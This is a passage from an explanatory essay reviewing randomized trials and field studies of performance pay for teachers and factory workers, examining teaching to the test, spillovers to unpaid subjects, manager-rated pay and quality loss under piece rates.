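Glewwe and colleagues, who had seen an earlier version of the Indian results, were not fully convinced. Some questions in unfamiliar formats and in subjects that didn't count towards teachers' pay were multiple choice, so exam technique might have raised those scores too. The comparison of question formats addresses this concern fairly well for maths and language, but it does not cover science and social studies.

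How the Indian teachers achieved the gains is less clear. As in Kenya, they did not come to school more often. Observers found 25 percent of teachers absent in bonus schools and 23 percent in comparison schools, with no clear difference in how many were actively teaching. But in interviews, 64 percent of teachers in bonus schools said they had specially prepared pupils for the end-of-year tests, compared with 32 percent in comparison schools. Teachers in bonus schools were also about three times as likely to mention classes outside school hours and twice as likely to mention practice tests.

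Teachers' reports of their own effort need checking. In Kenya, 75 percent of the teachers interviewed said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but their pupils reported no increase. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that pupils made more progress when their teachers reported extra classes or practice tests. The link with extra homework was too weak to distinguish from chance.

If the interviews are roughly right, Indian and Kenyan teachers both responded by adding exam preparation. Preparing students for an exam with new questions and free responses may involve more ordinary teaching than preparing them for a multiple-choice exam with a predictable format.

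### How a maths and language bonus could improve science

Better reading and arithmetic help children understand a science textbook and its tables of measurements, so pupils might have improved in science without any change in how their teachers taught it. Alternatively, the bonus may have led teachers to put more effort into every lesson.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman tried to tell which explanation was right. They used data from the comparison schools to predict each pupil's maths and language scores from earlier results and family and school background. The gap between actual and predicted scores measured how much more progress a pupil had made than expected. They then compared the science and social studies scores of pupils in bonus and comparison schools who had made similar progress in maths and language. If teachers in the bonus schools had also worked directly on science, their pupils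 should still have been ahead in it.

In the second year, the bonus schools' advantage fell from 0.18 SD to 0.01 SD in social studies and from 0.11 SD to −0.05 SD in science. Progress in language usually predicted results in the unpaid subjects better than progress in maths did, as one would expect if pupils benefited from reading better. Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that the bonus schools did nothing different in the unpaid subjects, and that the gains there came from better maths and especially better language.

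That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. Schools were randomly assigned to receive bonuses, but pupils' progress in maths was not random. If a teacher became more energetic in every lesson, scores in all four subjects would tend to rise together, and this calculation would attribute much of the science gain to maths and language. This could easily have happened, since most of these teachers taught every subject to their class.

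The spillover is positive in either case, but the explanation affects where else to expect one. If shared skills caused it, an unpaid task benefits only when it uses skills that the paid task has built up. In the theory's usual explanation for a positive spillover, the worker instead puts more effort into the unpaid task itself.

### Why the results differed

The size of the rewards is unlikely to explain the difference between the Kenyan and Indian results. A Kenyan prize was worth about 2 to 4 percent of a year's salary, similar to the average Indian bonus, although about half of the Kenyan schools won nothing.

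Kenyan teachers shared their reward with the whole school, so some may have left the hard work to colleagues. The Indian trial compared group and individual bonuses directly. They worked about equally well in the first year, but after two years the gains were 0.15 SD with group bonuses and 0.28 SD with individual ones, so individual bonuses were probably stronger. But Indian schools with group bonuses improved on the paid tests by about as much as the Kenyan schools improved on the government exams, so group rewards alone cannot explain why the Kenyan gains failed to show up on other exams. They may still have contributed, because a typical Kenyan school had 12 teachers, about six of them in the upper grades, and it is easier to leave the work to others in a larger group.

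Low starting effort doesn't distinguish the two countries either, because teachers in both were often absent. Both trials therefore met Derek Neal's condition for even a distorting bonus to help. The Indian bonuses also didn't work noticeably better for teachers who were often absent. If anything, they worked better for teachers whom observers more often saw actively teaching. But the observers visited while the bonuses were in force, so what they saw may partly reflect how teachers responded to the bonuses.

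The Kenyan result is more puzzling because skills can carry over from one test to another. In India, better Telugu, the language of the tests, helped pupils in social studies. In Kenya, the government exams covered seven subjects, all of which counted towards the prizes. The charity's second-year exams tested two of those subjects, English and maths, in a different format. If pupils had learned much more English, it should have helped them on both exams at least as readily as Telugu helped the Indian pupils. Most likely, the Kenyan pupils had gained little knowledge that could carry over.

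The best explanation seems to be the difference in the exams and how they were rewarded. The Kenyan government exams had a predictable multiple-choice format, and the prize formula gave teachers a large reward just for getting pupils to sit them. In India, at most 43 percent of the questions on any test were multiple choice, most questions were new, and an extra candidate added much less to a teacher's bonus. In terms of Baker's model, an hour of coaching, relative to an hour of good teaching, probably added less to the performance measure in India than in Kenya. But the trials also differed in country, decade, pupils' ages and teacher training, and Glewwe and colleagues thought it too difficult to say which difference mattered. A trial could settle the question by offering every teacher the same bonus and choosing at random which kind of exam would decide it.

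### Paid and unpaid tests in Tanzania

Pupils may also try harder on a test that affects their teacher's pay. A trial in Tanzania gives some idea of how much this matters, because it used tests that counted towards teachers' bonuses and tests with very similar content that didn't. The trial, reported in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* by Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, compared two kinds of bonus in 180 government schools that had taken part in an earlier trial. The bonuses rewarded results in grades 1 to 3 in maths, Kiswahili and, for some of the time, English.

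In 60 schools, a scheme called Levels paid teachers for each skill that a pupil mastered, such as subtraction or reading a sentence. In another 60, a scheme called Pay for Percentile placed pupils in groups with similar starting scores, ranked each group at the end of the year and paid teachers more for pupils who ranked higher. The remaining 60 had no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3.5 percent of annual pay. All the schools sat the test that determined the bonuses, and a sample of pupils in each took a separate research test that also included some science. The effects after two years, in SD, were:

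| Test | Levels | Pay for Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Paid test, maths and Kiswahili | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Unpaid test, maths and Kiswahili | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unpaid test, science | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Neither science result is statistically significant, so the trial does not confirm the positive spillover found in India. However, the margins of error make a loss of more than about 0.04 SD unlikely under either scheme, which is evidence against a large negative spillover.

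In maths and Kiswahili, the gain on the unpaid test was less than half the gain on the paid one. Mbiti and colleagues think that teachers who stood to earn a bonus encouraged their pupils to take the paid test seriously. They inferred this from the similar content of the two tests and did not measure pupils' effort. Cheating is an unlikely reason for the gap, because each pupil received one of ten versions of the paid test, and outside teams gave it and scored it electronically without any involvement from teachers.

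The same thing could have happened in Kenya, where some of the gap between the government exams and the charity's exams may reflect how hard pupils tried, as well as coaching and chance. A gap between paid and unpaid scores therefore does not prove that teachers taught to the test. Tanzanian teachers also raised the share of pupils who sat the paid test, by 5 percentage points under Levels and 3 under Pay for Percentile. Under Pay for Percentile, a pupil who missed the test was ranked at the bottom of the group.

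Mbiti and colleagues also asked pupils how their teachers treated them. About half of pupils in the comparison schools said their teacher called them by name, and the share was 8 percentage points higher under Levels. Under Pay for Percentile, the share who said their teacher hit them was 6 points lower than in the comparison schools, although this difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence is patchy, since each change was clear under only one of the two schemes, but neither suggests that bonuses made teachers harsher.

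### Whether the gains last

The year after the Kenyan prizes ended, the prize schools had lost almost all their advantage on the prize formula. Most of that advantage had come from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Teachers no longer had a reason to do this, and participation fell back to the level of the comparison schools. That part of the loss therefore doesn't show that pupils had learned little or forgotten what they learned.

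The marks of pupils who sat the exam are more relevant. Their estimated advantage fell from 0.14 SD to 0.08 SD and was no longer statistically significant. By then many pupils had left the sample, and Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out that those who remained had kept all their gains or lost all of them.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman object to reading much into such a decline, because the gains from almost all education programmes seem to shrink once the programmes stop. They also cite research on smaller classes in Tennessee and on Head Start, an American preschool programme, in which children benefited later in life even though their test score gains had faded. Glewwe and colleagues, however, cite programmes in the same part of Kenya whose effects on learning lasted. Fading is still weak evidence that the gains were superficial, particularly when the estimate is as imprecise as the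 Kenyan one.

The two-year Indian results don't show how much learning pupils keep after bonuses end, because teachers were still earning bonuses when their pupils took the tests. In a 2012 follow-up, Muralidharan reported that the effects of the individual bonuses persisted. That is encouraging, but effects measured while bonuses continue would not show how much pupils keep afterwards either.

In Tanzania, some pupils moved from the third grade, where their teachers could earn bonuses, to the fourth, where they could not. A year later, these pupils were no longer significantly ahead. Mbiti and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains fade, but the pupils may have gained little in the first place. On the unpaid tests, the first-year gain across the three bonus grades was only 0.06 SD under Levels, and there was no gain under Pay for Percentile. Neither result was statistically significant.

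### When the paid scores do not rise

Bonuses often fail to improve even the results they reward. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two randomized trials in the United States in which performance pay had no effect on pupils' learning, one by Goodman and Turner in New York and the other by Springer and colleagues in Tennessee.

These trials give reason to expect little from such bonuses, but they do not provide much evidence about spillovers, because teachers may have done no extra work on the paid subjects that could help or harm anything else. Teachers may instead have responded ineffectively, for example by taking time from science for practice papers that did not raise maths scores. That would harm science without any visible gain elsewhere, and researchers could detect it only by measuring science learning or how teachers spent their time.

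Reviews differ on how often the bonuses work. Center for Global Development's *Teacher Pay for Performance* summarizes a 2021 review of schemes in low- and middle-income countries. Most of the schemes did not improve learning, and the effects ranged from −0.08 to 0.32 SD. About half reported a gain of about 0.06 SD, compared with a median of about 0.1 SD for education programmes in those countries generally. IZA World of Labor's *How effective are financial incentives for teachers?* describes pay for student performance in developing countries as highly effective at low cost, but calls the evidence on individual bonuses in richer countries mixed. Education Endowment Foundation's *Performance pay* reports an average gain of one month's additional progress, but describes the evidence as very limited.

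None of these averages separates tests that determined teachers' pay from tests that did not. In Tanzania, the same bonus had less than half the effect in the same subjects when the test did not count towards pay. A review that mixes the two kinds of test could therefore make one scheme look better than another just because researchers judged it by the test that determined pay.

### Coaching and cheating when more is at stake

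The Kenyan and Indian rewards were modest, and no teacher risked losing a job. Glewwe and colleagues describe American programmes with higher stakes that seem to have produced more distortion, although none of this research was randomized. In Kentucky, Daniel Koretz estimated gains of 0.5 to 0.6 SD on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but much smaller gains on another test. In Chicago, where schools with low scores could go on probation, scores rose most on the skills that the exam tested, and some schools moved more pupils into special education. Some Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on important test days.

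Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that 4 to 5 percent of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after the city attached greater consequences to exam results.

Researchers found only isolated cases of cheating in the randomized trials. In one Kenyan prize school, teachers and exam monitors together helped pupils cheat, and the charity disqualified the school for that year. Glewwe and colleagues searched the exam papers for suspicious runs of questions that a whole class had answered correctly, and found few. The prizes also had a similar effect on the closely monitored national exam, where cheating would have been harder. In India, outside teams of five evaluators gave the tests in each school, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers at a supervised central location the same day. Two cases of cheating were still discovered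 in the second year, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman dropped both from their analysis.

In a review summarized by the Center for Global Development, adverse effects such as cheating or teaching to the test were reported for 20 percent of schemes. The true share could be higher, because teaching to the test can't be detected by comparing results only on the exam tied to pay.

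## Does pay tied to tests harm what tests leave out?

Tests that don't affect teachers' pay can show whether pupils learned more than the pay-linked exam required, as they did in India but apparently not in Kenya. They don't measure whether pupils enjoyed school less or had a harsher teacher. Brown and Andrabi looked for both of these harms in Pakistan. They also tried letting managers decide who deserved a raise, instead of basing pay on test results.

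### Three kinds of raise

The trial covered 234 schools in a private chain that serves well-off families. Brown and Andrabi randomly assigned each school to one of three pay plans for 2018. In the flat-pay schools, every teacher got a 5 percent raise. In the other two groups, the raise depended on a teacher's rank within the school. The top tenth of teachers got a 10 percent raise, the bottom 2 percent of teachers got none, and those in between got 7, 5 or 2 percent.

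Under test-based pay, teachers were ranked by how much their pupils' scores improved. As with Pay for Percentile in Tanzania, the formula compared pupils only with others who had started at a similar level, so a teacher with weak pupils had as good a chance of ranking high as one with strong pupils. Under manager-rated pay, the principal or vice principal scored each teacher. Managers could choose what to reward but had to set between four and ten criteria for each teacher. These included test targets, better lesson plans and help with after-school events.

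Both schemes offered the same set of raises, so any difference between their effects should come from the measure rather than the money at stake. The chain wanted more schools on manager-rated pay, so four times as many schools used it as used each of the other plans. This makes the estimates for test-based pay less precise.

### Higher scores under both schemes

Compared with flat pay, test-based pay raised scores by 0.092 SD and manager-rated pay by 0.086 SD. The significance levels in Brown and Andrabi's tables imply that the margins of error run from about 0 to 0.19 SD for test-based pay and from about 0.01 to 0.16 SD for manager-rated pay.

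Pupils seem to have learned more, rather than just practised for the chain's exams. The January 2019 test included questions on the previous year's material and questions from international tests such as PISA and TIMSS. The chain's exams never include either kind, so teachers had no reason to drill them. On the previous year's material, the gains were 0.19 SD under test-based pay and 0.14 SD under manager-rated pay. On the international questions, they were 0.12 and 0.09 SD.

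However, the January test also counted towards the raises of teachers on test-based pay. If those teachers encouraged pupils to try harder on it, as teachers may have done in Tanzania, scores would have risen on every question, including the unfamiliar ones. Test-based pay may then have produced less learning than manager-rated pay, even though the scores were almost equal.

### What pupils said about school

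In the same month, about 15,000 pupils in 126 of the schools answered a survey. The table shows the effect of each performance scheme compared with flat pay, in standard deviations (SD). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the pay plans had the same effect.

| Survey area | Test-based pay | Manager-rated pay | p-value for the gap between the two schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
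| All areas combined | −0.033 (p = 0.29) | +0.017 (p = 0.37) | 0.09 |
| Love of learning | −0.088 (p = 0.12) | 0.000 (p = 0.99) | 0.08 |
| Wanting to change schools | +0.086 (p = 0.07) | −0.032 (p = 0.39) | below 0.01 |
| Ethical behaviour | −0.022 (p = 0.61) | +0.011 (p = 0.69) | 0.40 |
| Outlook on the wider world | +0.025 (p = 0.63) | +0.049 (p = 0.18) | 0.58 |
| Inquisitiveness | −0.006 (p = 0.92) | −0.022 (p = 0.54) | 0.72 |

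The best estimate is that test-based pay slightly harmed pupils' social and emotional development compared with flat pay, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no harm. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.10 SD to a gain of 0.03 SD for all areas combined, and from a loss of 0.20 SD to a gain of 0.02 SD for love of learning.

The two performance schemes differ more clearly from each other. Pupils scored 0.05 SD lower overall under test-based pay than under manager-rated pay. About a third of that gap comes from the small rise under manager-rated pay, so the gap is larger than the harm done by test-based pay.

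With five areas, there is a fair chance that at least one would have a p-value below 0.10 by luck. The result for love of learning could be due to chance. The result for wanting to change schools is harder to dismiss, because its p-value stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by five. However, that result is based on a single survey question.

Andrabi and Brown publicly registered the trial reported in *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers* (2019) about two months after the pupils had answered the survey, so the registration date doesn't show that they chose the outcomes before seeing any results. But the four areas other than wanting to change schools were the chain's own priorities, which it displays on school walls, so the researchers did not simply pick whichever ones showed a loss.

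"Love of learning" is also an imprecise label. Pupils said whether they enjoyed their classes, gave up when work was difficult, got distracted easily and could spend hours on one problem, so a lower score could mean less enjoyment or less concentration.

### What happened in the classroom

Brown and Andrabi's team scored video from 142 schools. In flat-pay schools, teachers spent about 8 seconds of every 20 minutes on test preparation, such as practice tests or advice on multiple-choice questions. Under test-based pay, the figure was about 43 seconds, or five times as much. This increase is clearly larger than chance would produce. There was no clear increase under manager-rated pay.

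Teachers on test-based pay also lectured more. Their score for pupil-centred teaching fell by 0.12 points from an average of 4.93 on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant drop. Brown and Andrabi also report more shouting and punitive discipline. Their table combines these with other signs of a harsh or supportive atmosphere in a single score, which fell by 0.08 points from an average of 5.64, a change significant only at the 10 percent level.

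These are small changes in an average lesson. Even under test-based pay, teachers spent less than 4 percent of lesson time on test preparation. Some teaching also improved, as both performance schemes raised the score for adapting lessons to different pupils by about 0.11 points. The video evidence is valuable because it is consistent with the survey but does not depend on pupils' opinions.

Teachers on manager-rated pay could have biased the comparison by behaving especially well on camera, thinking their manager might see them. The researchers told teachers that only the research team would watch the footage. Teachers seemed most aware of the camera in the first hour, and leaving that hour out hardly changed the results.

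Before the trial, the researchers asked teachers which kind of contract they preferred. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan*, the changes in classroom behaviour appeared mainly among teachers who had not chosen performance pay. Imposing test-based pay on everyone may therefore do more harm than offering it to volunteers. But teachers who volunteer probably differ in other ways, so something other than their choice may have protected their pupils.

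### What managers rewarded

Brown and Andrabi asked managers to rate imaginary teachers who varied at random in pupils' test progress, classroom management and attendance. Managers gave test progress about twice the weight of either of the others, so they did not protect the rest of the job by ignoring test scores. Moving from the middle to the top tenth on test progress raised a teacher's rating by about 0.7 standard deviations.

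Managers could also take other things into account. Under manager-rated pay, teachers came to work on about six more days than under flat pay, where the average was 145. That increase was significant only at the 10 percent level, but the evidence was stronger for a smaller increase of about three days among teachers who had worked both terms and taken no long leave. The ratings managers actually gave were also lower for teachers with a more negative classroom atmosphere, although this link was weak. A teacher on manager-rated pay who shouted at a class to get better scores might therefore have been rated higher for the scores but lower for the atmosphere.

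Managers' judgement was an imperfect guide to good teaching. They gave lower ratings to teachers whose pupils did more of the talking, although the video scorers counted pupil talk as a good sign.

### Noise and distortion

Brown and Andrabi attribute the results to differences in distortion and noise between the schemes. Distortion, in Baker's sense, means that pay rewards the wrong things. Noise is the part of pay that depends on things other than the teacher's actions, such as a difficult class or a manager's mistake.

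In this trial, more noise in the ranking would weaken the incentive to work, just as a smaller bonus would. Each school gave out a fixed set of raises, so if luck played a larger part in the ranking, an extra hour of work would do less to improve a teacher's position. This differs from economists' usual worry about noise, which is that workers dislike risk.

Teachers first answered questions about their own pay plan. Those on manager-rated pay were more likely than those on test-based pay to say that hard work led to a higher raise and that the raise was within their control. On average, they saw their plan as 0.14 SD less noisy. Teachers also said how a colleague who wanted a higher raise should spend ten extra hours a week. Those on manager-rated pay recommended slightly more administrative work and slightly less test preparation, but the difference in test preparation was not statistically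 significant.

Brown and Andrabi then estimated how much noise in pay matters. Teachers judged how accurately their manager would rate three of their colleagues. An inaccurate manager should make pay noisier only where the manager's rating decides it. The researchers therefore compared accurate with inaccurate managers in the manager-rated schools, and subtracted the same difference in the other schools. They estimate that a 1 SD increase in perceived noise lowers test scores by 0.17 SD.

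Managers had agreed goals with their teachers a month before anyone knew which pay plan the school would get. Some managers stressed test scores, and others stressed professional development, lesson quality or administration. Where the goals later affected pay, a stronger focus on test scores was associated with higher scores but worse social and emotional outcomes, although the loss was significant only at the 10 percent level. A focus on professional development was associated with higher scores and no detectable loss. Leaving pay to managers may therefore do little to prevent this distortion if the managers care mostly about tests.

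Finally, they combined the estimates to explain the gap in test scores between manager-rated and test-based pay:

effect of less noise = −0.17 × −0.14 = +0.024 SD

effect of different priorities = −0.03 SD

The sum is −0.006 SD, almost exactly the measured gap. The same calculation explains less than half of the gap in social and emotional outcomes.

The near-perfect match for test scores is only weak evidence, because the margin of error for the effect of noise runs from almost zero to a loss of about 0.35 SD. Less noise could therefore have contributed anything from nothing to 0.05 SD. The same method also gives an implausible and very imprecise estimate that 1 SD more noise cuts working time by 13 hours in a 40-hour week.

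The argument also depends heavily on what teachers believe. Those with inaccurate managers thought their pay was noisier even in schools where the manager's rating had no effect on it, so their answers may partly reflect general distrust of the manager. Schools were randomly assigned to pay plans but not to managers, so a manager whom teachers consider accurate may also run a calmer school or give better advice, and either could make a bonus more effective.

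Teachers' beliefs about pay can be wrong, too. Brown (2026), in *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers*, found that when managers' ratings determined raises in the same trial, women received raises about 20 percent lower than those of equally productive men. There was almost no gap when managers gave ratings only as feedback. Yet teachers, on average, saw no bias against women in their managers' ratings.

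Random assignment supports the finding that pupils did better on some measures under manager-rated pay, whatever the reason. Noise and distortion are a plausible explanation, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the finding.

### When managers can't judge the work

Brown and Andrabi found no detectable effect of manager-rated pay on test scores in schools whose managers were in the least accurate fifth, according to their teachers. Teachers thought these managers typically misjudged colleagues by more than two steps on the five-step scale for raises. A manager's age, sex and experience made no clear difference.

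This pattern fits the idea that workers ignore a bonus if they think the person awarding it can't recognize good work, but doesn't prove it, because the inaccurate managers may have had other failings.

Better evidence comes from a second experiment within the trial, which required managers to observe some randomly chosen teachers more often. Managers visited these teachers' classrooms about 50 percent more often in the three months before the ratings were due. Brown found that the managers then predicted teachers' performance more accurately, and the gap between men's and women's raises shrank by more than half.

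Managers didn't seem to think that women taught worse. In a later survey about imaginary teachers, they favoured those whose spouse was not working when deciding on a raise, but not when deciding on a score. Most of the men in these schools were their household's only earner, while most of the women were not. Managers apparently used their discretion to help families they thought needed the money, and did so more when they knew less about the teaching. Ratings can therefore also be distorted by whatever else the manager cares about.

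An AI company that paid raters according to a reviewer's scores would face a similar problem if the reviewer saw too little of the work to judge it.

### A broader formula in Rwanda

An employer can also keep a fixed formula but have it measure more of the job. *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-year test of this in 164 Rwandan primary schools. Half of a teacher's score came from pupils' progress in five subjects, and the other half came from the teacher's attendance, lesson preparation and conduct of lessons.

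The top fifth of teachers in each district earned a bonus of 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15 percent of a year's salary. Every teacher in the comparison schools received 20,000 francs, so both plans cost the same on average.

The researchers made the formula hard to cheat. They tested a random sample of pupils from each class, drawn in the first year from the start-of-year register, so teachers gained nothing by keeping weak pupils away. Half the pupils in the first year's final test had not taken the opening one, which discouraged teachers from coaching only the children already tested. Inspectors arrived unannounced to check the other parts of the score.

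Among newly hired teachers, the results were:

| Outcome | Effect of the bonus | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' learning, first year | +0.06 SD | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| Pupils' learning, second year | +0.16 SD | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| Presence at school | +8 percentage points | 2 to 14 |
| Conduct of lessons, scored from 0 to 3 | +0.10 points | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| Having a lesson plan | +2 percentage points | −13 to 16 |

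The effect on learning appeared smaller for teachers who were already in the schools, but the difference could be due to chance. As in Pakistan, the test that measured learning also counted towards the bonus, so some of the gain may reflect pupils trying harder.

The three other parts of the score responded differently, although all of them counted towards pay. The improvement in presence is convincing, because teachers did not know when an inspector would come and the head teacher had to show the inspector that each teacher was there. The improvement in conduct is less convincing, because a teacher can teach an unusually good lesson while someone is watching. Leaver and colleagues accept that the better teaching may have occurred only during inspections.

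The number of lesson plans barely changed, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could have been a useful improvement or a similar decline. Inspectors checked only whether a plan existed, so even a clear increase would not have shown that teachers planned better lessons.

### What a broader measure can protect

Adding a task to the formula gives workers a reason to keep doing it. It may do nothing for the tasks that remain outside. The worked example from the theory can show this with a third task. Suppose that a teacher can put effort into test results (x), conduct of lessons (y) and pupils' curiosity (z), and that every pair of tasks competes as before, with k = 0.5. The cost of moving away from the flat-pay levels is then

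cost = (x² + y² + z²)/2 + 0.5(xy + xz + yz)

and the teacher's best choices are:

| Pay per unit of effort | Change in test results (x) | Change in conduct (y) | Change in curiosity (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for test results only | +4.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 each for test results and conduct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 each for test results and conduct | +3 | +3 | −3 |

Splitting the bonus between test results and conduct keeps teachers from neglecting conduct, but their effort on curiosity still falls by as much as before. Adding a conduct bonus to the full bonus for test results doubles that fall, because teachers then have two reasons to take time from curiosity.

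This result depends on every pair of tasks competing. If a kinder classroom also makes children more curious, paying for conduct could protect curiosity without anyone measuring it. The Pakistani results are consistent with such a link, since a harsher atmosphere and less love of learning both appeared under test-based pay, but they don't show that one caused the other. A manager's rating has an advantage over a fixed formula because a manager can respond to harm that nobody thought to list, provided the manager notices the harm and cares about it.

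The Rwandan trial can't show whether its broad formula prevented the kind of harm seen in Pakistan, because it had no group of schools that paid for test results alone, and Leaver and colleagues did not measure pupils' development beyond their scores. The researchers also randomly varied which pay plan they advertised to applicants, and gave new recruits 2,000 francs to divide between themselves and school supplies for pupils. Teachers who had applied for jobs advertised with performance pay gave away about 10 percentage points less of the money than other recruits. Their pupils learned at least as much in the tested subjects, but the researchers point out that children taught by less generous teachers might become less generous themselves.

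## Does quality fall when workers are paid for quantity?

Researchers can count mistakes in a factory, while in schools they have to infer hidden quality from surveys, video and unpaid tests. The secret inspectors in the Chinese factories found that a quantity bonus led some workers to make more mistakes. Other workplace studies have found little or no loss of quality. A common explanation is that the employers in those studies could see and punish bad work. Two more recent experiments in China help to test this explanation.

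### The bonus in the Chinese factories

Between April 2009 and July 2012, Hong and colleagues ran nine sessions in five firms that made clocks, alarm devices and GPS equipment. The 126 workers each worked alone on simple jobs, such as packing wall clocks or wedging parts into clock modules. Of these workers, 64 were at three firms that paid a flat hourly wage, and the other 62 were at two firms that paid mainly by the piece.

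Each session began with a few hours of ordinary work, which the researchers used to set a target. The target was usually about one standard deviation above average output, a level workers had reached in only 12 percent of those hours. In one clock session, the target was 700 parts an hour and the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each part above it. Bonuses averaged about 40 percent of base pay.

In the 2015 draft, the bonus raised output by 16.2 percent compared with an encouraging letter alone, and raised the defect rate by 72.4 percent. These averages conceal a large difference between the two kinds of base pay:

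| | Flat base pay | Piece-rate base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the bonus on output | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Effect of the bonus on the defect rate, as the draft reports it | +97.0% | not statistically significant |
| Average defect rate in ordinary work | 1.90% | 0.13% |
| Average defect rate with the letter alone | 2.37% | 0.12% |
| Average defect rate with the bonus | 3.16% | 0.13% |

The article that Hong and colleagues published in 2018 reports the same pattern.

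### How many more mistakes?

Flat-pay workers got most of the work right even with the bonus, despite the 97 percent rise in mistakes. For every 1,000 chances to make a mistake, they made about 19 in ordinary work, 24 with the letter and 32 with the bonus. When the starting rate is low, a small change can be a large percentage rise. One extra mistake per 1,000 is a 100 percent rise for a worker who was making one, but a 5 percent rise for a worker who was making 20.

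The averages also imply a smaller effect than the draft reports, since going from 2.37 to 3.16 percent is an increase of about a third. The figure of 97 percent comes from a statistical model that uses the logarithm of each worker's hourly defect rate. Zero has no logarithm, and about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers added 0.0000001 to every rate. On a log scale, that number is very far from an ordinary defect rate.

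Suppose that in 8 hours out of 100, a worker goes from no defects to a defect rate of 2 percent, and nothing else changes. The average defect rate rises by only 0.16 percentage points, but its average logarithm rises by about 0.98, which counts as a 98 percent increase under the draft's method. If the researchers had instead added 0.0001 to each defect rate before taking logarithms, the increase would be 42 percent.

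Hong and colleagues state that their results are robust to the size of the added number and qualitatively the same with the plain defect rate. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but the averages are a better guide to its size. The averages also leave some doubt, because the difference in average defect rates between the bonus and the letter across all nine sessions had a p-value of 0.06.

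The factories probably still gained from the extra output. Suppose a flat-pay worker who received only the letter completes 1,000 steps in an hour and makes 24 mistakes. If the bonus raises output by 29 percent and the defect rate to 3.16 percent, the worker completes 1,290 steps and makes about 41 mistakes, which gives the factory about 273 more correct steps and 17 more faulty ones. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory loses only if a faulty step costs more than about 16 correct steps are worth. A badly fitted circuit in an alarm could quite possibly cost that much, though a crooked label is unlikely to.

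### Why the pieceworkers' quality held steady

Workers who already earned a piece rate did not make noticeably more mistakes with the bonus, but they did not work much faster either. They reached the hourly target in 30 percent of hours with the bonus, compared with 87 percent for flat-pay workers. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already working near their limit. Because their output rose so little, they provide a weak test of the theory.

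There is also no sign that pieceworkers stayed more careful than flat-pay workers when they sped up. In the draft's estimates, each 1 percent increase in output came with a 3.8 percent rise in the defect rate among pieceworkers, compared with 1.7 percent among flat-pay workers. The estimate for pieceworkers is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it does not suggest that their quality held up as output rose.

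The two groups also did different jobs. The pieceworkers wedged parts into clock modules or twined metal threads, while the flat-pay workers mostly packed and labelled finished goods. Even before the bonus, the defect rate was 14 times as high in the flat-pay jobs. Hong and colleagues think it unlikely that different kinds of people had chosen the two kinds of pay, because a factory chooses its form of base pay to suit its main products, and the jobs in the experiment were side jobs that required little training. But the researchers randomized only the bonus, and the pieceworkers' jobs may have been harder to get wrong.

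The encouraging letter increased the flat-pay workers' output by 21 percent, and the draft's log model shows no rise in their defects. Hong and colleagues infer that people can do this work faster without making more mistakes, which would mean that workers with the bonus chose to be less careful. The averages fit this explanation less well, because the flat-pay workers' defect rate rose by about 0.5 percentage points with the letter and by a further 0.8 with the bonus. Some of the mistakes may therefore have been a by-product of speed.

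### Windshields, trees and fruit

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, the American windshield company, moved its installers from an hourly wage to about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of around $11 an hour. Lazear explains that a bad installation usually shows up quickly as a broken windshield, and that the company can easily tell who fitted it. The installer then has to pay for the new glass and fit it in his own time before he gets any more paid jobs.

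Safelite also relied on peer pressure. Under another system that Lazear describes, it assigned the repair at random to someone in the same shop, who did it without pay. The other installers knew who had caused the problem, and if he caused problems too often, they pressed him to improve or resign.

Under either system, careless work was costly or at least unpleasant for the person responsible, so Safelite's success is a poor guide to how a piece rate affects quality that nobody checks.

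Tree planters in British Columbia also worked under supervision. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, randomly assigned nine planters to work some days on a piece rate and some on a fixed wage. To keep the experiment secret, the firm told them it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land. The planters averaged 1,256 trees a day on the piece rate and 1,037 on the fixed wage. The firm checked planting quality and found no difference between the two pay schemes.

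This is reassuring about piece rates with inspection, but the planters were already used to piecework, since the firm normally paid piece rates on more than 99 percent of planting days. The experiment removed the piece rate for a few days instead of introducing one. Planters who had learned to work quickly to the firm's standard may have kept the same technique on a fixed wage. With only nine planters, a small difference in quality would also have been hard to detect.

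Workers paid for quantity sometimes maintain quality even when their employer cannot monitor it individually. *Relative and Absolute Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2004) followed 142 fruit pickers on a British farm through the 2002 season. In the first half, the farm used relative pay, with a rate per kilogram that fell when the group as a whole picked faster. It then switched to an ordinary piece rate, and output per hour rose by at least 50 percent. The pickers also had to sort the fruit into a better class for supermarkets and a lower one for markets. Sorting did not get worse after the switch, although the farm could not trace mistakes to individual pickers.

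However, the pickers had a reason to rush under both schemes. In a group of 40, an average picker who worked 10 percent faster under relative pay would still have earned nearly 10 percent more. Bandiera and colleagues argue that pickers held back mainly because working faster lowered their colleagues' pay. The study therefore does not compare flat pay with a piece rate, and some careless sorting may have been normal from the start.

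Even so, the pickers worked much faster after the switch. If speed left them less time to sort, mistakes should have increased. Perhaps sorting takes almost no time, because a picker has to look at the fruit anyway. Pickers may also have sorted carefully because there were supervisors in the fields and the farm offered work one day at a time, with no guarantee of more. The farm changed everyone's pay on the same day, so an unrelated change, such as fruit becoming easier to classify later in the season, could also have hidden a decline in care.

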